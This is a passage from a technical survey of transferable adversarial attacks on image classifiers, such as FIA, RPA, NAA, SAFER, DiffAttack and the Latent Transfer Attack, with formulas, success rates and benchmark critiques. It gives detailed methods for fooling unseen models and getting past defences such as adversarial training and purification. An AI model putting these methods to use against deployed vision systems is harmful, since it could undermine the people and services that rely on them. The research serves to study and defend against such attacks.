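The attack lowers features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Masking preserves the object's outline and general texture but changes the fine detail. The gradients of the object's features should therefore stay similar across the masked copies, while gradients specific to the surrogate should fluctuate and cancel out.

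Suppose a layer has three features. The first supports "dog" in every network, the second counts against "dog" in every network, and the third matters only to the surrogate. The surrogate's gradients might be:

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Masked copy 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Masked copy 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Masked copy 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Masked copy 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
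| Average of the masked copies | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the attacker can change the features by either (−3, 1, 0) or (−1, 0, −3) within the pixel budget. The clean image's gradient predicts that the first change will lower the surrogate's score by 7 and the second by 11, so the attacker would choose the second. The averaged gradient predicts reductions of 7 and 2, so the attacker would choose the first. The first change is better against a victim that ignores the third feature. Dividing by $C$ rescales all the weights equally and does not affect the choice.

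FIA is closely related to an ordinary attack on the score. By the chain rule, the gradient of $w \cdot \phi_l(x')$ with respect to the image is $J^\top w$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the features. The gradient of the score itself is $J^\top g$, where $g$ is the score's gradient with respect to the features at the current image. If the attacker used one unmasked copy, the first step would be the same in both attacks. However, FIA averages $g$ over many copies and keeps the resulting weights fixed as the image changes. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, explain that the weights are kept fixed because recomputing them during the attack would make them increasingly dependent on the surrogate.

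Wang, Guo and colleagues used 30 copies of each image and ten attack steps, and let each pixel change by at most 16 out of 255. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FIA fooled Inception-v4 83.5% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the momentum attack and 42.4% for the Feature Disruptive Attack. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it fooled each of six other ordinary networks more than 92% of the time. They dropped 30% of the pixels when attacking ordinary networks and 10% when attacking adversarially trained ones, so an attacker needs to know the type of victim to choose the best setting. Middle layers worked best, and the researchers chose the exact layer for each surrogate by trial.

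### Patches instead of pixels

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so dropping one removes little information. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes the Random Patch Attack (RPA), which alters whole squares. In each copy of the image, the attacker multiplies the pixels in randomly chosen squares by random numbers between 0 and 1. The squares are 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, and the width changes from one copy to the next. RPA is otherwise the same as FIA.

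When attacks built on Inception-v3 were tested on Inception-ResNet-v2, a related but larger network, RPA succeeded 84.0% of the time and FIA 79.3%. But RPA averaged over 60 copies and FIA over 30. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, gave both attacks 30 copies, and RPA's lead on Inception-ResNet-v2 fell from 4.7 to 2.3 percentage points. Its lead on VGG-16 did not fall, so the patches themselves seem to help a little.

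*SMP-Attack* (2025) proves that FIA and RPA are special cases of one scheme that differ only in the shape and size of their patches. It adds irregular patches that follow changes of colour, and so tend to follow object edges. Attacks transferred best when the patches varied in both size and shape.

### Attributing the score to each neuron

A gradient may also understate a feature's importance. Suppose a score rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat beyond that. If the activation is 4, the gradient is zero, although the feature may account for the entire score. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, address this saturation by following the gradient along a path from a black image $x^0$ to the real image $x$. With $x_\alpha = x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)$, their Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA)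 assigns to neuron $j$, whose activation is $\phi_j$, the amount

$$A_j = \sum_i (x_i - x^0_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi_j}(x_\alpha)\,\frac{\partial \phi_j}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's output for the correct label and $i$ runs over the pixels. These amounts sum to $F(x) - F(x^0)$, so they divide the whole change in output among the neurons of the layer.

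Computing the formula directly takes a separate gradient for every neuron, or nearly a million gradients at each point on the path. Zhang, Wu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the two derivatives under the integral do not vary together along the path. The average of their product then equals the product of their averages, and

$$A_j \approx \left(\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x^0)\right)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi_j}(x_{m/n})$$

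The assumption affects the result. If both derivatives are 1 at one point and 3 at another, the average of their products is 5, but the product of their averages is 4. Zhang, Wu and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that the layers before and after the chosen one are independent in most networks, but they do not measure how closely the assumption holds.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (NAA) tests weighting positive and negative attributions differently and transforming them with logarithms, squares and other functions. Equal weights with no transformation worked best. With these choices, the attack minimises the sum of the approximate attributions, in which the black image's activations contribute only a constant. NAA then has the same objective as FIA, $w \cdot \phi_l(x')$, except that $w$ averages gradients over darkened copies of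 the image instead of masked ones.

NAA's largest gains were on adversarially trained victim models. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Zhang, Wu and colleagues report success rates of 50.5% for NAA and 36.1% for FIA on a version of Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples from several networks. Luo and colleagues used FIA's recommended 10% masking for such victims and measured 49.9% for NAA and 43.3% for FIA.

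### Black-box features

*Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack abbreviated BFA. According to the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, BFA computes the feature weights from the intermediate images of an iterated gradient attack, to suppress features specific to the surrogate and strengthen those that other models use. It also changes FIA's objective to treat positive and negative features separately.

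Neither NAA nor BFA is reliably better than the simpler attacks, FIA and RPA. *SMP-Attack* tests all four on the same ten victims, five of them adversarially trained. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average success rate is 58.7% for FIA, 62.1% for RPA, 63.8% for NAA and 68.1% for BFA. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it is 78.1% for FIA, 83.9% for RPA, 53.2% for NAA and 66.3% for BFA. NAA therefore goes from leading FIA by 5 points to trailing it by 25 when the surrogate changes, which should not happen if NAA's weights measured the importance of features to all networks more accurately.

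### SAFER

Luo and colleagues argue that masks and patches mostly alter an image's semantic content, meaning the broad shapes carried by its low spatial frequencies. Convolutional networks also rely on textures and edges, which lie in the high frequencies and which they call abstract features. They first computed FIA's weights from copies of the image with random noise in the high frequencies. This improved transfer from Inception-v3 to seven other networks, and noise across a wider band improved it more.

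Their full method is SAFER, short for Semantic and Abstract Features Disruption. It transforms each copy twice before computing the gradient. The first step, BlockMix, cuts the image into a grid of 5 by 5 blocks and replaces each block, with probability 0.1, by the corresponding block of an image from another class. On average, this changes two or three of the 25 blocks. The second step, Self-Mix, converts the image to its frequency spectrum with the discrete cosine transform $D$, adds a weaker, rotated copy of the spectrum, and converts the result back:

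$$\text{Self-Mix}(x) = D^{-1}\left[D(x) + \mu\, R_\beta(D(x))\right]$$

Here $R_\beta$ rotates the spectrum by a random angle of up to 45 degrees in either direction, and $\mu = 0.4$ sets the strength of the copy. The attack includes BlockMix because Self-Mix alone hardly changes the semantic content. It then proceeds as in FIA, with 30 copies, ten steps and a budget of 16 out of 255.

The table gives success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The last column averages the rates over seven convolutional victims, four ordinary networks and three adversarially trained ones. It excludes Swin, which is a vision transformer.

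| Attack success rate (%), Luo and colleagues | VGG-16 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Same, adversarially trained | Swin | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 39.6 | 39.8 | 7.7 | 20.4 | 27.7 |
| FIA | 71.4 | 80.1 | 23.5 | 50.9 | 59.7 |
| RPA | 75.7 | 82.4 | 25.7 | 54.0 | 62.2 |
| NAA | 70.1 | 81.3 | 30.2 | 54.3 | 62.8 |
| SAFER | 78.2 | 85.9 | 31.5 | 59.0 | 66.2 |

SAFER beats NAA by an average of 3.4 points, or by 3.1 if the surrogate is included, as it is in Luo and colleagues' average. The lead is largest on VGG-16, at 8.1 points, and about one point on the adversarially trained networks. On five vision transformers, SAFER succeeded 43.8% to 59.5% of the time, 2.6 to 5.9 points more than the best earlier attack. Luo and colleagues also tested eight other defences. SAFER succeeded only 6.8% of the time against one that cleans images with a trained network before classifying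 them, and 24.1% to 76.4% of the time against the other seven.

In Luo and colleagues' tests, the average over the seven victim models was 48.6% with the BlockMix transformation alone, 60.8% with Self-Mix alone, and 66.1% with both.

### Several steps in feature space

FIA, RPA, NAA and SAFER all fix one direction in feature space and push the image's features along it. In *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that such attacks are essentially equivalent to a single step along the direction of feature importance, however many steps they take in pixel space. Their attack takes several steps in feature space, guided by feature importance, and then searches for an image that produces the resulting features.

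### Shared object features or averaged gradients

High transfer rates alone do not confirm the hypothesis that object features matter to every network, because averaging might help for a different reason. The gradient at a single image reflects small irregularities in the surrogate, and averaging over altered copies smooths them out whether or not they relate to the object. *DMFP* (2025) analyses the masks this way, treating them as a form of dropout, a training technique that switches off random units to prevent overfitting.

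The argument for FIA also has a gap. Masking tests whether a gradient is stable within one network, but the hypothesis is about agreement between networks. If the third feature in the numerical example had a gradient of 3 in all four masked copies, the average would also be 3, and the attacker would still target a feature that no other network uses.

Wang, Guo and colleagues compared three objectives: a plain feature distance with no weights, weights from the clean image's gradient, and weights from the averaged gradient. The averaged gradient did best by a large margin in every test, but both explanations predict that averaging helps. The researchers also show pictures in which the averaged gradient is cleaner than the raw one and more concentrated on the object, but they do not measure what share of the total weight falls on the object.

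The results for SAFER suggest that the kind of copy matters much less than the averaging. Attacks that drop pixels, alter patches, darken the image or mix its frequencies all average between about 60% and 63% on the seven victims, while the momentum attack averages 27.7%. BlockMix alone does worse, perhaps because it changes so little of each copy. However, the momentum attack lacks averaging and also uses a different objective from the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

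Luo and colleagues' explanation also conflicts with the original one from Wang, Guo and colleagues, who argue that the copies should preserve the features that matter and vary the rest, so that the unwanted gradients cancel. Luo and colleagues vary textures and semantic content to direct the attack at both. But if the copies scramble a texture, its gradient should fluctuate across them and count for less in the average. High-frequency noise may therefore succeed because it removes the surrogate's dependence on fine detail, not because it identifies textures that all networks share.

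Averaging gradients can also produce high transfer without using hidden features. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an attack that averages the ordinary label gradient over random points near the current image had an average success rate of 67.9%, compared with 38.6% for FIA and 71.6% for BFA. The label-gradient attack repeats the averaging at every step, whereas FIA does it once, so they require different amounts of computation.

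A test on detectors of AI-generated images weakly supports the hypothesis that FIA owes its advantage to object features. These detectors classify images as real or generated, so the correct answer does not depend on which object is in the picture. Zhu and colleagues built attacks on one detector and tried them on five others. On four of the five, accuracy after FIA was within 1.3 percentage points of accuracy after the momentum attack, which fits the hypothesis. But two of those four were only about 60% accurate before any attack, which left little room for a difference. On the fifth, FIA reduced accuracy to 40.4% and the momentum attack to 51.7%, so FIA can help even when the task does not involve classifying objects.

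A decisive experiment would keep the averaging and vary the object content, for example by using only the weights inside the object's outline in one run and only those outside it in another. Another option is to compute averaged weights in two separately trained networks and check whether they highlight the same parts of the image. The ablations of FIA, NAA and SAFER include neither test, so they support gradient averaging as a technique but leave the hypothesis about shared object features largely untested.

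## Perturbing the latent code of an image generator

The feature-guided attacks described so far rely on the surrogate's own hidden features. Another group of attacks brings in a second model, made up of an encoder $E$, which turns an image into a code, and a decoder $D$, which turns a code back into an image. The attacker encodes a photograph, changes the code, and decodes the result into an adversarial image:

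$$x^{adv} = D(z), \qquad z = \underset{z' \in Z(x)}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal{L}(f(D(z')), y)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, to which the attacker has full access, and $Z(x)$ is the set of codes the attacker allows for the image $x$. The loss is the ordinary label loss and has no term for the classifier's hidden features. Papers call these feature-space or latent-space attacks, where the space is the generator's rather than the classifier's. The attacks change the image the classifier receives and do not perturb its activations directly. An ordinary pixel attack is the special case in which the encoder and decoder leave their input unchanged.

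### Changing style and keeping content

In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) took their latent code from research on style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. Their ImageNet encoder is the first nine convolutional layers of VGG-19. They treat each channel's mean and standard deviation as the image's style, and the pattern of high and low values within each channel as the image's content.

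The attacker changes only the style. For a channel $c$ with mean $\mu_c$, each activation $B_{hwc}$ becomes

$$B'_{hwc} = e^{\tau^\sigma_c}\left(B_{hwc} - \mu_c\right) + e^{\tau^\mu_c}\,\mu_c, \qquad |\tau^\sigma_c|,\ |\tau^\mu_c| \le \epsilon$$

The first factor scales the channel's spread, and the second scales its mean. Xu and colleagues set $\epsilon = \ln 1.5$ for untargeted attacks, which keeps each factor between 2/3 and 1.5, and $\epsilon = \ln 2$ for targeted attacks. Suppose a channel holds the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a mean of 3. Multiplying the spread by 1.5 and the mean by 2/3 gives −1, 0.5, 2 and 6.5. The values keep their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The encoder's last layer has 512 channels, so the attacker adjusts only 1,024 numbers, compared with 150,528 colour values in a typical pixel attack.

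The decoder must turn the altered features into a believable picture. Xu and colleagues trained it on pairs of images from the same class. They gave one image's features the channel means and spreads of the other's, and trained the decoder to produce an image whose encoding matches the combined features. This assumes that two images of a class share their content and differ only in style, which is only roughly true, since two photographs of dogs may also differ in pose and background. During the attack, the optimiser raises the classifier's loss while keeping the decoded image's features close to the intended ones.

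### Pixel-based defences

Xu and colleagues ran the attack directly on defended classifiers and reported these results in the published version of their paper, *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation* (2021). The "decoder only" column is for images that were encoded and decoded without a change of style.

| Accuracy (%) of the defended model | No attack | Decoder only | PGD | Style attack |
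|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with PGD | 77.8 | 77.4 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 85.0 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet, feature denoising, targeted attack | 61.3 | 64.7 | 42.6 | 11.4 |
| ImageNet, feature denoising, untargeted attack | 61.3 | 64.0 | 12.5 | 1.3 |

Decoding alone does not reduce accuracy, so the errors come from the change in style. The style attack was allowed much larger pixel changes than PGD. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, PGD changed each value by at most 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the largest change under the style attack was 0.27. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the figures were 0.03 and 0.86, and decoding alone already produced changes of 0.88. The results show that robustness to small pixel changes does not extend to large changes of style, but not that the style attack finds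 weaknesses PGD would miss at an equal budget. Xu and colleagues say they do not mean to claim that their attack is superior.

They also report that the two attacks move the encoder's features by similar distances. But they first normalised every channel to zero mean and unit spread, which removes the two statistics that the style attack changes. A perfectly decoded style change would therefore have a distance of zero, and the distance they measured is mostly decoding error. On ImageNet, the untargeted style attack moved the normalised features by 236 units, while the decoder alone moved them by 214.

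One detector adds noise to an input and measures how the last hidden layer responds. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.6% of PGD images but only 0.04% of the style images. On ImageNet, it caught 25.3% of the style images but also flagged 19.2% of unaltered images.

Adversarial training on style attacks gave limited protection. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way still failed on 73.3% of style attacks, compared with 94.0% for a network trained on PGD and 100% for an ordinary one. It gained little against PGD, which fooled it 92.7% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two attacks target different spaces, although they describe this part of the study as preliminary.

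All of these experiments attack a model whose weights the attacker knows, so they provide no evidence about transfer.

### Which picture looks real

To test whether people notice the changes, Xu and colleagues showed 110 participants pairs of an original photograph and its altered version, each for three seconds, and asked which was realistic. Participants picked the altered image 41.9% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

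That average covers eleven strengths of attack, including one that allows no change of style. With factors of up to 1.1, the changes were nearly invisible, and people chose the altered image 48.6% of the time, but the classifier was still right on 51.6% of images. With factors of up to 1.5, the setting used in the main untargeted experiments, the classifier's accuracy fell to 4.7%, but the changes were more noticeable, and people chose the altered image 35.8% of the time.

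Participants preferred the style images to those from an attack that shifts hue and saturation (79% to 20%) and to those from an attack that recolours the image (67% to 33%). They preferred PGD images to the style images (60% to 40%), though PGD succeeded 58% of the time on that model, compared with 88% for the style attack.

### DiffAttack

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model called Stable Diffusion. The attack runs the last 5 of 20 denoising steps backwards to find a partly noisy code that reproduces the photograph. It then adjusts this code 30 times, each time denoising it into an image and measuring the surrogate's loss.

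Two more terms use the diffusion model's attention maps. Stable Diffusion links each region of an image to the words of a caption. One term spreads the attention for the correct label's name evenly over the picture, so that the diffusion model also can no longer locate the object. The other keeps the links between image regions close to their original values, which preserves the layout. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) groups DiffAttack with a later attack on Stable Diffusion's codes and with attacks on face recognition.

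With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack reduced the average accuracy of ten other networks from about 89% to 39.2%. The momentum attack reduced it to 49.8%, and the best pixel attack in the comparison reduced it to 40.9%. DiffAttack transferred best from four of the six surrogates, but from Inception-v3 it transferred worse than the momentum attack, with average accuracy at 65.4% under DiffAttack and 60.6% under the momentum attack.

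Chen and colleagues also tested what the diffusion model contributes. They compared DiffAttack, without its term for misdirecting attention, with an attack that optimised the pixels directly for the same number of steps. When both were crafted on Inception-v3, the average accuracy of ordinary victim networks was 74.5% under the pixel attack and 66.5% under the diffusion attack. The gap was wider on four adversarially trained networks, at 68.0% against 46.9%. But only the pixel attack had to keep its changes within 16 out of 255. Adding the attention term to the diffusion attack lowered accuracy on the ordinary networks by only about one point, to 65.4%.

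### The Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, dropped the denoising steps. Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) does the compressing and decompressing. The Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) uses only this autoencoder, with its weights fixed, and minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f(t(D(z))), y\right)\right] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\ |D(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon\right)$$

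over the code $z$. In the first term, $t$ is a random resizing and cropping of the decoded image. Shaar and colleagues average the loss over four of these at each step, because the decoder's images are 256 pixels wide while most classifiers take 224, and a change that works at one size may fail after resizing. The second term is a penalty on every colour value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$, which they set to 16 out of 255, with $\lambda = 10$. The search takes 150 steps. Every ten steps, it also blurs the accumulated change in the code slightly to suppress small artefacts.

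The penalty is soft, so the attack may exceed the budget if the gain in the first term is large enough. Pixel attacks clip the image instead. Shaar and colleagues argue that clipping does not suit their method because encoding the clipped image again would not preserve the structure of the code.

They used ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 as surrogates, perturbed 1,000 photographs, and tested the resulting images on nine networks, four of them based wholly or partly on transformers. For each of two surrogates, the table compares LTA with the feature-guided attack that had the highest average. The last column excludes the surrogate.

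| Attack success rate (%) | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of eight victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: Pixel2Feature Attack | 98.8 | 83.1 | 39.4 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-50: LTA | 96.3 | 82.9 | 71.3 | 91.4 | 88.7 |
| VGG-16: perturbation decay | 83.3 | 86.2 | 32.9 | 79.0 | 76.7 |
| VGG-16: LTA | 99.0 | 98.4 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 98.3 |

Shaar and colleagues report average success rates for LTA of 89.9% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 92.4% with ResNet-152 and 98.4% with VGG-16. These averages include the surrogate's own errors, but leaving them out makes little difference. With ResNet-50, LTA's gain comes entirely from the transformer victims, and the Pixel2Feature Attack does slightly better on the convolutional ones. LTA also did well against defences that try to clean an image before classifying it. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it succeeded 88.1% of the time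 against a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, while no other attack exceeded 41.4%.

### How large the changes are

The image-quality figures that Shaar and colleagues publish suggest that much of this success comes from exceeding the budget. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two images are closer. For values between 0 and 1 it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -20\log_{10}(\mathrm{RMS})$$

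where RMS is the root-mean-square change per colour value. If no value changes by more than 16 out of 255, the RMS cannot exceed 16/255 either, so the PSNR must be at least 24.05 decibels. LTA's average is 22.26 from ResNet-50 and 18.75 from VGG-16. These correspond to RMS changes of about 20 and 29 out of 255, so a typical change is larger than the stated maximum. The attacks with a hard limit all average above 24.05.

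The penalty is too small to keep the image within the budget. If every colour value exceeds the limit by 10 out of 255, the penalty is only $10 \times 10/255$, or about 0.4, while the classifier's loss has no upper bound. Shaar and colleagues found that the average success rate stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9% for budgets from 4 to 32. An enforced limit would have changed the success rate over that range.

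They also removed parts of the method, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, to see what each part contributes. The last column shows their PSNR converted to an RMS change.

| Version of the attack | Average success (%) | PSNR (dB) | RMS change (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 10.2 | 25.98 | 13 |
| Optimise the code | 96.8 | 19.87 | 26 |
| with random resizing and cropping | 98.1 | 19.31 | 28 |
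| with the pixel penalty | 96.5 | 20.24 | 25 |
| with smoothing | 82.0 | 22.98 | 18 |
| with all three | 89.9 | 22.26 | 20 |

Optimising the code alone accounts for most of the success. Random resizing adds a little, and the penalty changes almost nothing. Smoothing brings the image closer to the original but lowers success by nearly 15 points. In every comparison, the version with the larger pixel change transfers better.

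### Smooth changes and shared features

Shaar and colleagues attribute the high transfer to the decoder, which turns a small change in the code into a smooth change across many pixels, whereas pixel attacks produce fine noise. They argue that smooth changes, which have low spatial frequencies, disturb features that convolutional networks and transformers share, while fine noise exploits features specific to one architecture.

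Their measurements support the first half of this. In the Fourier spectra of 100 perturbations, LTA concentrated more of its energy at low frequencies than any other attack they tested. The second half remains an inference because they did not measure hidden features in any victim model.

The ablations do not settle whether smoothness caused the transfer. If it did, more smoothing might be expected to help, but strengthening the blur reduced average success from 97.8% to 82.3%. However, the blur also makes the perturbation smaller, which could explain the drop. The result for VGG-16 is just as ambiguous. Shaar and colleagues attribute it to VGG's simpler and more generic features, but LTA also changes the pixels about 50% more when it uses VGG-16 as the surrogate than when it uses ResNet-50.

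Perturbation size cannot fully explain the transfer rates. In the same tests, DiffAttack with ResNet-50 as the source model had a PSNR of 23.31 and an average success rate of 51.1%. LTA with smoothing and the penalty but no random resizing had almost the same PSNR, 23.09, and an average success rate of 81.9%. Both decode from Stable Diffusion, so using an image generator is not enough for high transfer. To isolate the effect of smoothness, one could restrict a pixel attack to low frequencies and compare it with LTA at the same RMS change.

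### Making the comparison fair

A pixel budget limits the finished image directly. Xu and colleagues instead limit the factors applied to each channel, Chen and colleagues use attention maps to limit damage to the layout, and LTA uses its soft penalty. None of these constraints can be converted into a pixel budget, and decoding adds its own error. In LTA, encoding and decoding an unaltered photograph changes it by an RMS of 13 out of 255.

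One fair test would hold every attack to the same hard limit. The attacker could subtract the decoded original from the decoded adversarial image, which removes much of the reconstruction error, and add the difference to the photograph. The attacker would then clip the result so that no pixel value differs from the photograph's by more than 16 out of 255. Because this clipping happens once, after the search, Shaar and colleagues' objection to clipping and re-encoding does not apply. The attacks would probably succeed less often, but how much less is unknown.

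The alternative is to drop the pixel limit for all attacks and compare them at equal visibility to people. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) asked 346 participants to rate real and adversarial images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack counted as imperceptible only if its images' average rating was within 0.2 of the real images' average, and none of the six attacks tested came close. DiffAttack's images averaged −1.39 and the real ones 1.00. Automatic scores are a poor substitute for human judgement here. A combination of automatic quality measures ranked a recolouring attack best, although participants had rated it lowest.

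Visibility also depends on the model under attack. Fazlija and colleagues built their images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which may require larger changes than an ordinary network. Shaar and colleagues ran a small study with eight participants, using images built on ordinary networks. Participants judged 57.0% of DiffAttack's images to be unmodified, compared with 19.0% of LTA's, 11.5% of the Pixel2Feature Attack's and 91.5% of the real photographs. LTA's changes are therefore about as easy to notice as those of a strong pixel attack. DiffAttack's images look more natural but transfer less well, which Wang and colleagues also observed in their benchmark.

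## Comparing the attacks under one protocol

Wang and colleagues tested many of these attacks under the same conditions using a software library called *TransferAttack*. Several feature-guided attacks did much worse in this benchmark than in the papers that introduced them.

The test set is 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, each with a correct label and an assigned target label. ResNet-50 is the usual surrogate. The victims include three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). There are also five defences:

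- an adversarially trained network
- a denoiser guided by the classifier's own features
- randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote
- a network trained to purify images
- DiffPure, which purifies them with a diffusion model

The perturbation budget is 16 out of 255. Untargeted attacks take ten steps of size 1.6, and targeted attacks take 300 steps. Feature-guided attacks use the momentum update by default, so the plain momentum attack is the natural baseline.

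### Untargeted attacks

The benchmark's published averages cover all thirteen models, including the surrogate, and several do not match the individual scores. The table gives each published average, the average recalculated from the scores, and averages for the victim models alone.

| Untargeted success (%) | Published average | Recalculated | Three convolutional victims | Four transformers | Five defences | All twelve victims |
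|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (baseline) | 38.3 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Direction from all steps | 36.8 | 33.8 | 48.2 | 16.7 | 25.8 | 28.4 |
| Intermediate Level Attack | 37.7 | 39.4 | 55.6 | 25.1 | 29.4 | 34.5 |
| FIA | 38.6 | 41.0 | 59.1 | 24.7 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| NAA | 40.5 | 40.6 | 52.8 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| RPA | 59.5 | 60.2 | 82.7 | 52.2 | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| Perturbation decay | 63.3 | 62.5 | 81.8 | 60.6 | 45.5 | 59.6 |
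| Pixel2Feature Attack | 69.3 | 69.3 | 93.2 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 66.8 |
| BFA | 71.6 | 71.1 | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 | 68.9 |

The Intermediate Level Attack, which enlarges an existing attack's effect at a middle layer, beats the momentum baseline by only 1.4 points on the twelve victims. Its margin over plain I-FGSM, which averages 21.7% on the same victims, is much larger. The later version that combines directions from every step falls below the momentum baseline, although Li and colleagues found it better than the Intermediate Level Attack in their own tests.

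Small differences in success rate can also arise by chance. With 1,000 images, a success rate of 40% on one victim has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/1000}$, or about 1.5 percentage points. Averaging over victims reduces this error less than averaging independent results would, because every victim is tested on the same images.

FIA, the original importance-weighted attack, gains about three points over the baseline. BFA, which tries to suppress features specific to the surrogate, more than doubles the baseline's average. It raises success from 14.5% to 52.7% on ViT and from 17.9% to 78.0% against the feature-guided denoiser. Wang and colleagues credit BFA's separate treatment of positive and negative features.

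BFA's lead over FIA may depend on the setup. In *SMP-Attack*, FIA did better than BFA from the same surrogate architecture. The victims were different, which could explain the reversal, but so could a different choice of weights or layer. RPA is also hard to judge, because it leads FIA by 21 points here but by only 2.5 in Luo and colleagues' tests on Inception-v3.

### The adversarially trained victim

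On the adversarially trained network, the success rate is 39.7% for plain iteration, 40.6% for the momentum attack and 44.6% for BFA. The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, and plain iteration barely transfers to most other victim models, so the narrow range suggests that most of these errors occur without any attack.

A better measure would include only images the victim classified correctly beforehand:

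$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\#\{f(x) = y \text{ and } f(x^{adv}) \neq y\}}{\#\{f(x) = y\}}$$

Suppose a network misclassifies 380 of 1,000 clean photographs. After the attack, it still misclassifies those 380, along with 26 others. The ordinary success rate is 40.6%, but the corrected rate, which counts only photographs the network classified correctly before the attack, is 26/620, or 4.2%. The real number of clean errors may be different, but without that number, an untargeted success rate of 40% on a robust model is weak evidence of transfer.

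### Clean feature mixup

The ranking changes for targeted attacks, where clean feature mixup (CFM) is the best feature-based method in the benchmark. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) proposes CFM because an attack may rely on a few features that work especially well on the surrogate. CFM makes those features less reliable during the search, so the attack has to use others too.

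The attacker first passes a batch of clean images through the surrogate and stores their features at the fully connected layers and the deeper convolutional ones. At each later step, every one of these layers has a 10% chance of mixing some stored features into the current ones. For an attacked image $x'$ and a clean image $x_j$ chosen at random from the batch, the mixture is

$$\tilde{\phi}_l = (1-\alpha)\odot\phi_l(x') + \alpha\odot\phi_l(x_j)$$

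The vector $\alpha$ has one random entry per channel, between 0 and 0.75. If an activation's stored value is 4, the attack has raised it to 10, and the entry for its channel is 0.25, then the later layers receive $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 4 = 8.5$. The attacker then adjusts the image to raise the surrogate's raw score for the target class. The mixing takes place only inside the surrogate, and the finished attack is an ordinary image.

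If the clean image is the attacked image's own original, the mixture pulls the surrogate back toward the correct answer. Otherwise, it usually pulls the surrogate toward another class. Perturbation decay uses the same formula with $x_j = x$ and a fixed $\alpha = 1 - 1/\gamma$, so it includes only the first kind of interference.

Byun and colleagues added CFM to an attack that already used momentum, random resizing and blurred gradients. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average targeted success rate on nine other networks rose from 44.0% to 72.0%. Storing the features takes one extra forward pass, and mixing them adds little computation.

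They then removed or replaced parts of the method, using a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten victim models that are harder to fool. The full method had an average success rate of 61.9%. Mixing in only the image's own clean features lowered this to 55.7%. Using the other images' current, already attacked features instead of their clean ones gave 59.2%, and using one mixing ratio for all channels gave 61.0%. Interference from other images therefore contributes most, and it matters less that their features are clean. These tests measure only success rates, so they do not show directly that CFM uses a wider range of features.

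### Targeted attacks

The benchmark gives these results for the 300-step targeted test. Feature-space fine-tuning starts from a finished adversarial image. It then strengthens features of the target class at a middle layer and weakens those of the original class.

| Targeted success (%) | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained | Published average | All twelve victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
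| Raw-score attack | 57.2 | 22.8 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 97.3 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 13.3 | 6.3 |
| CFM | 99.1 | 54.2 | 21.6 | 0.2 | 37.7 | 32.4 |
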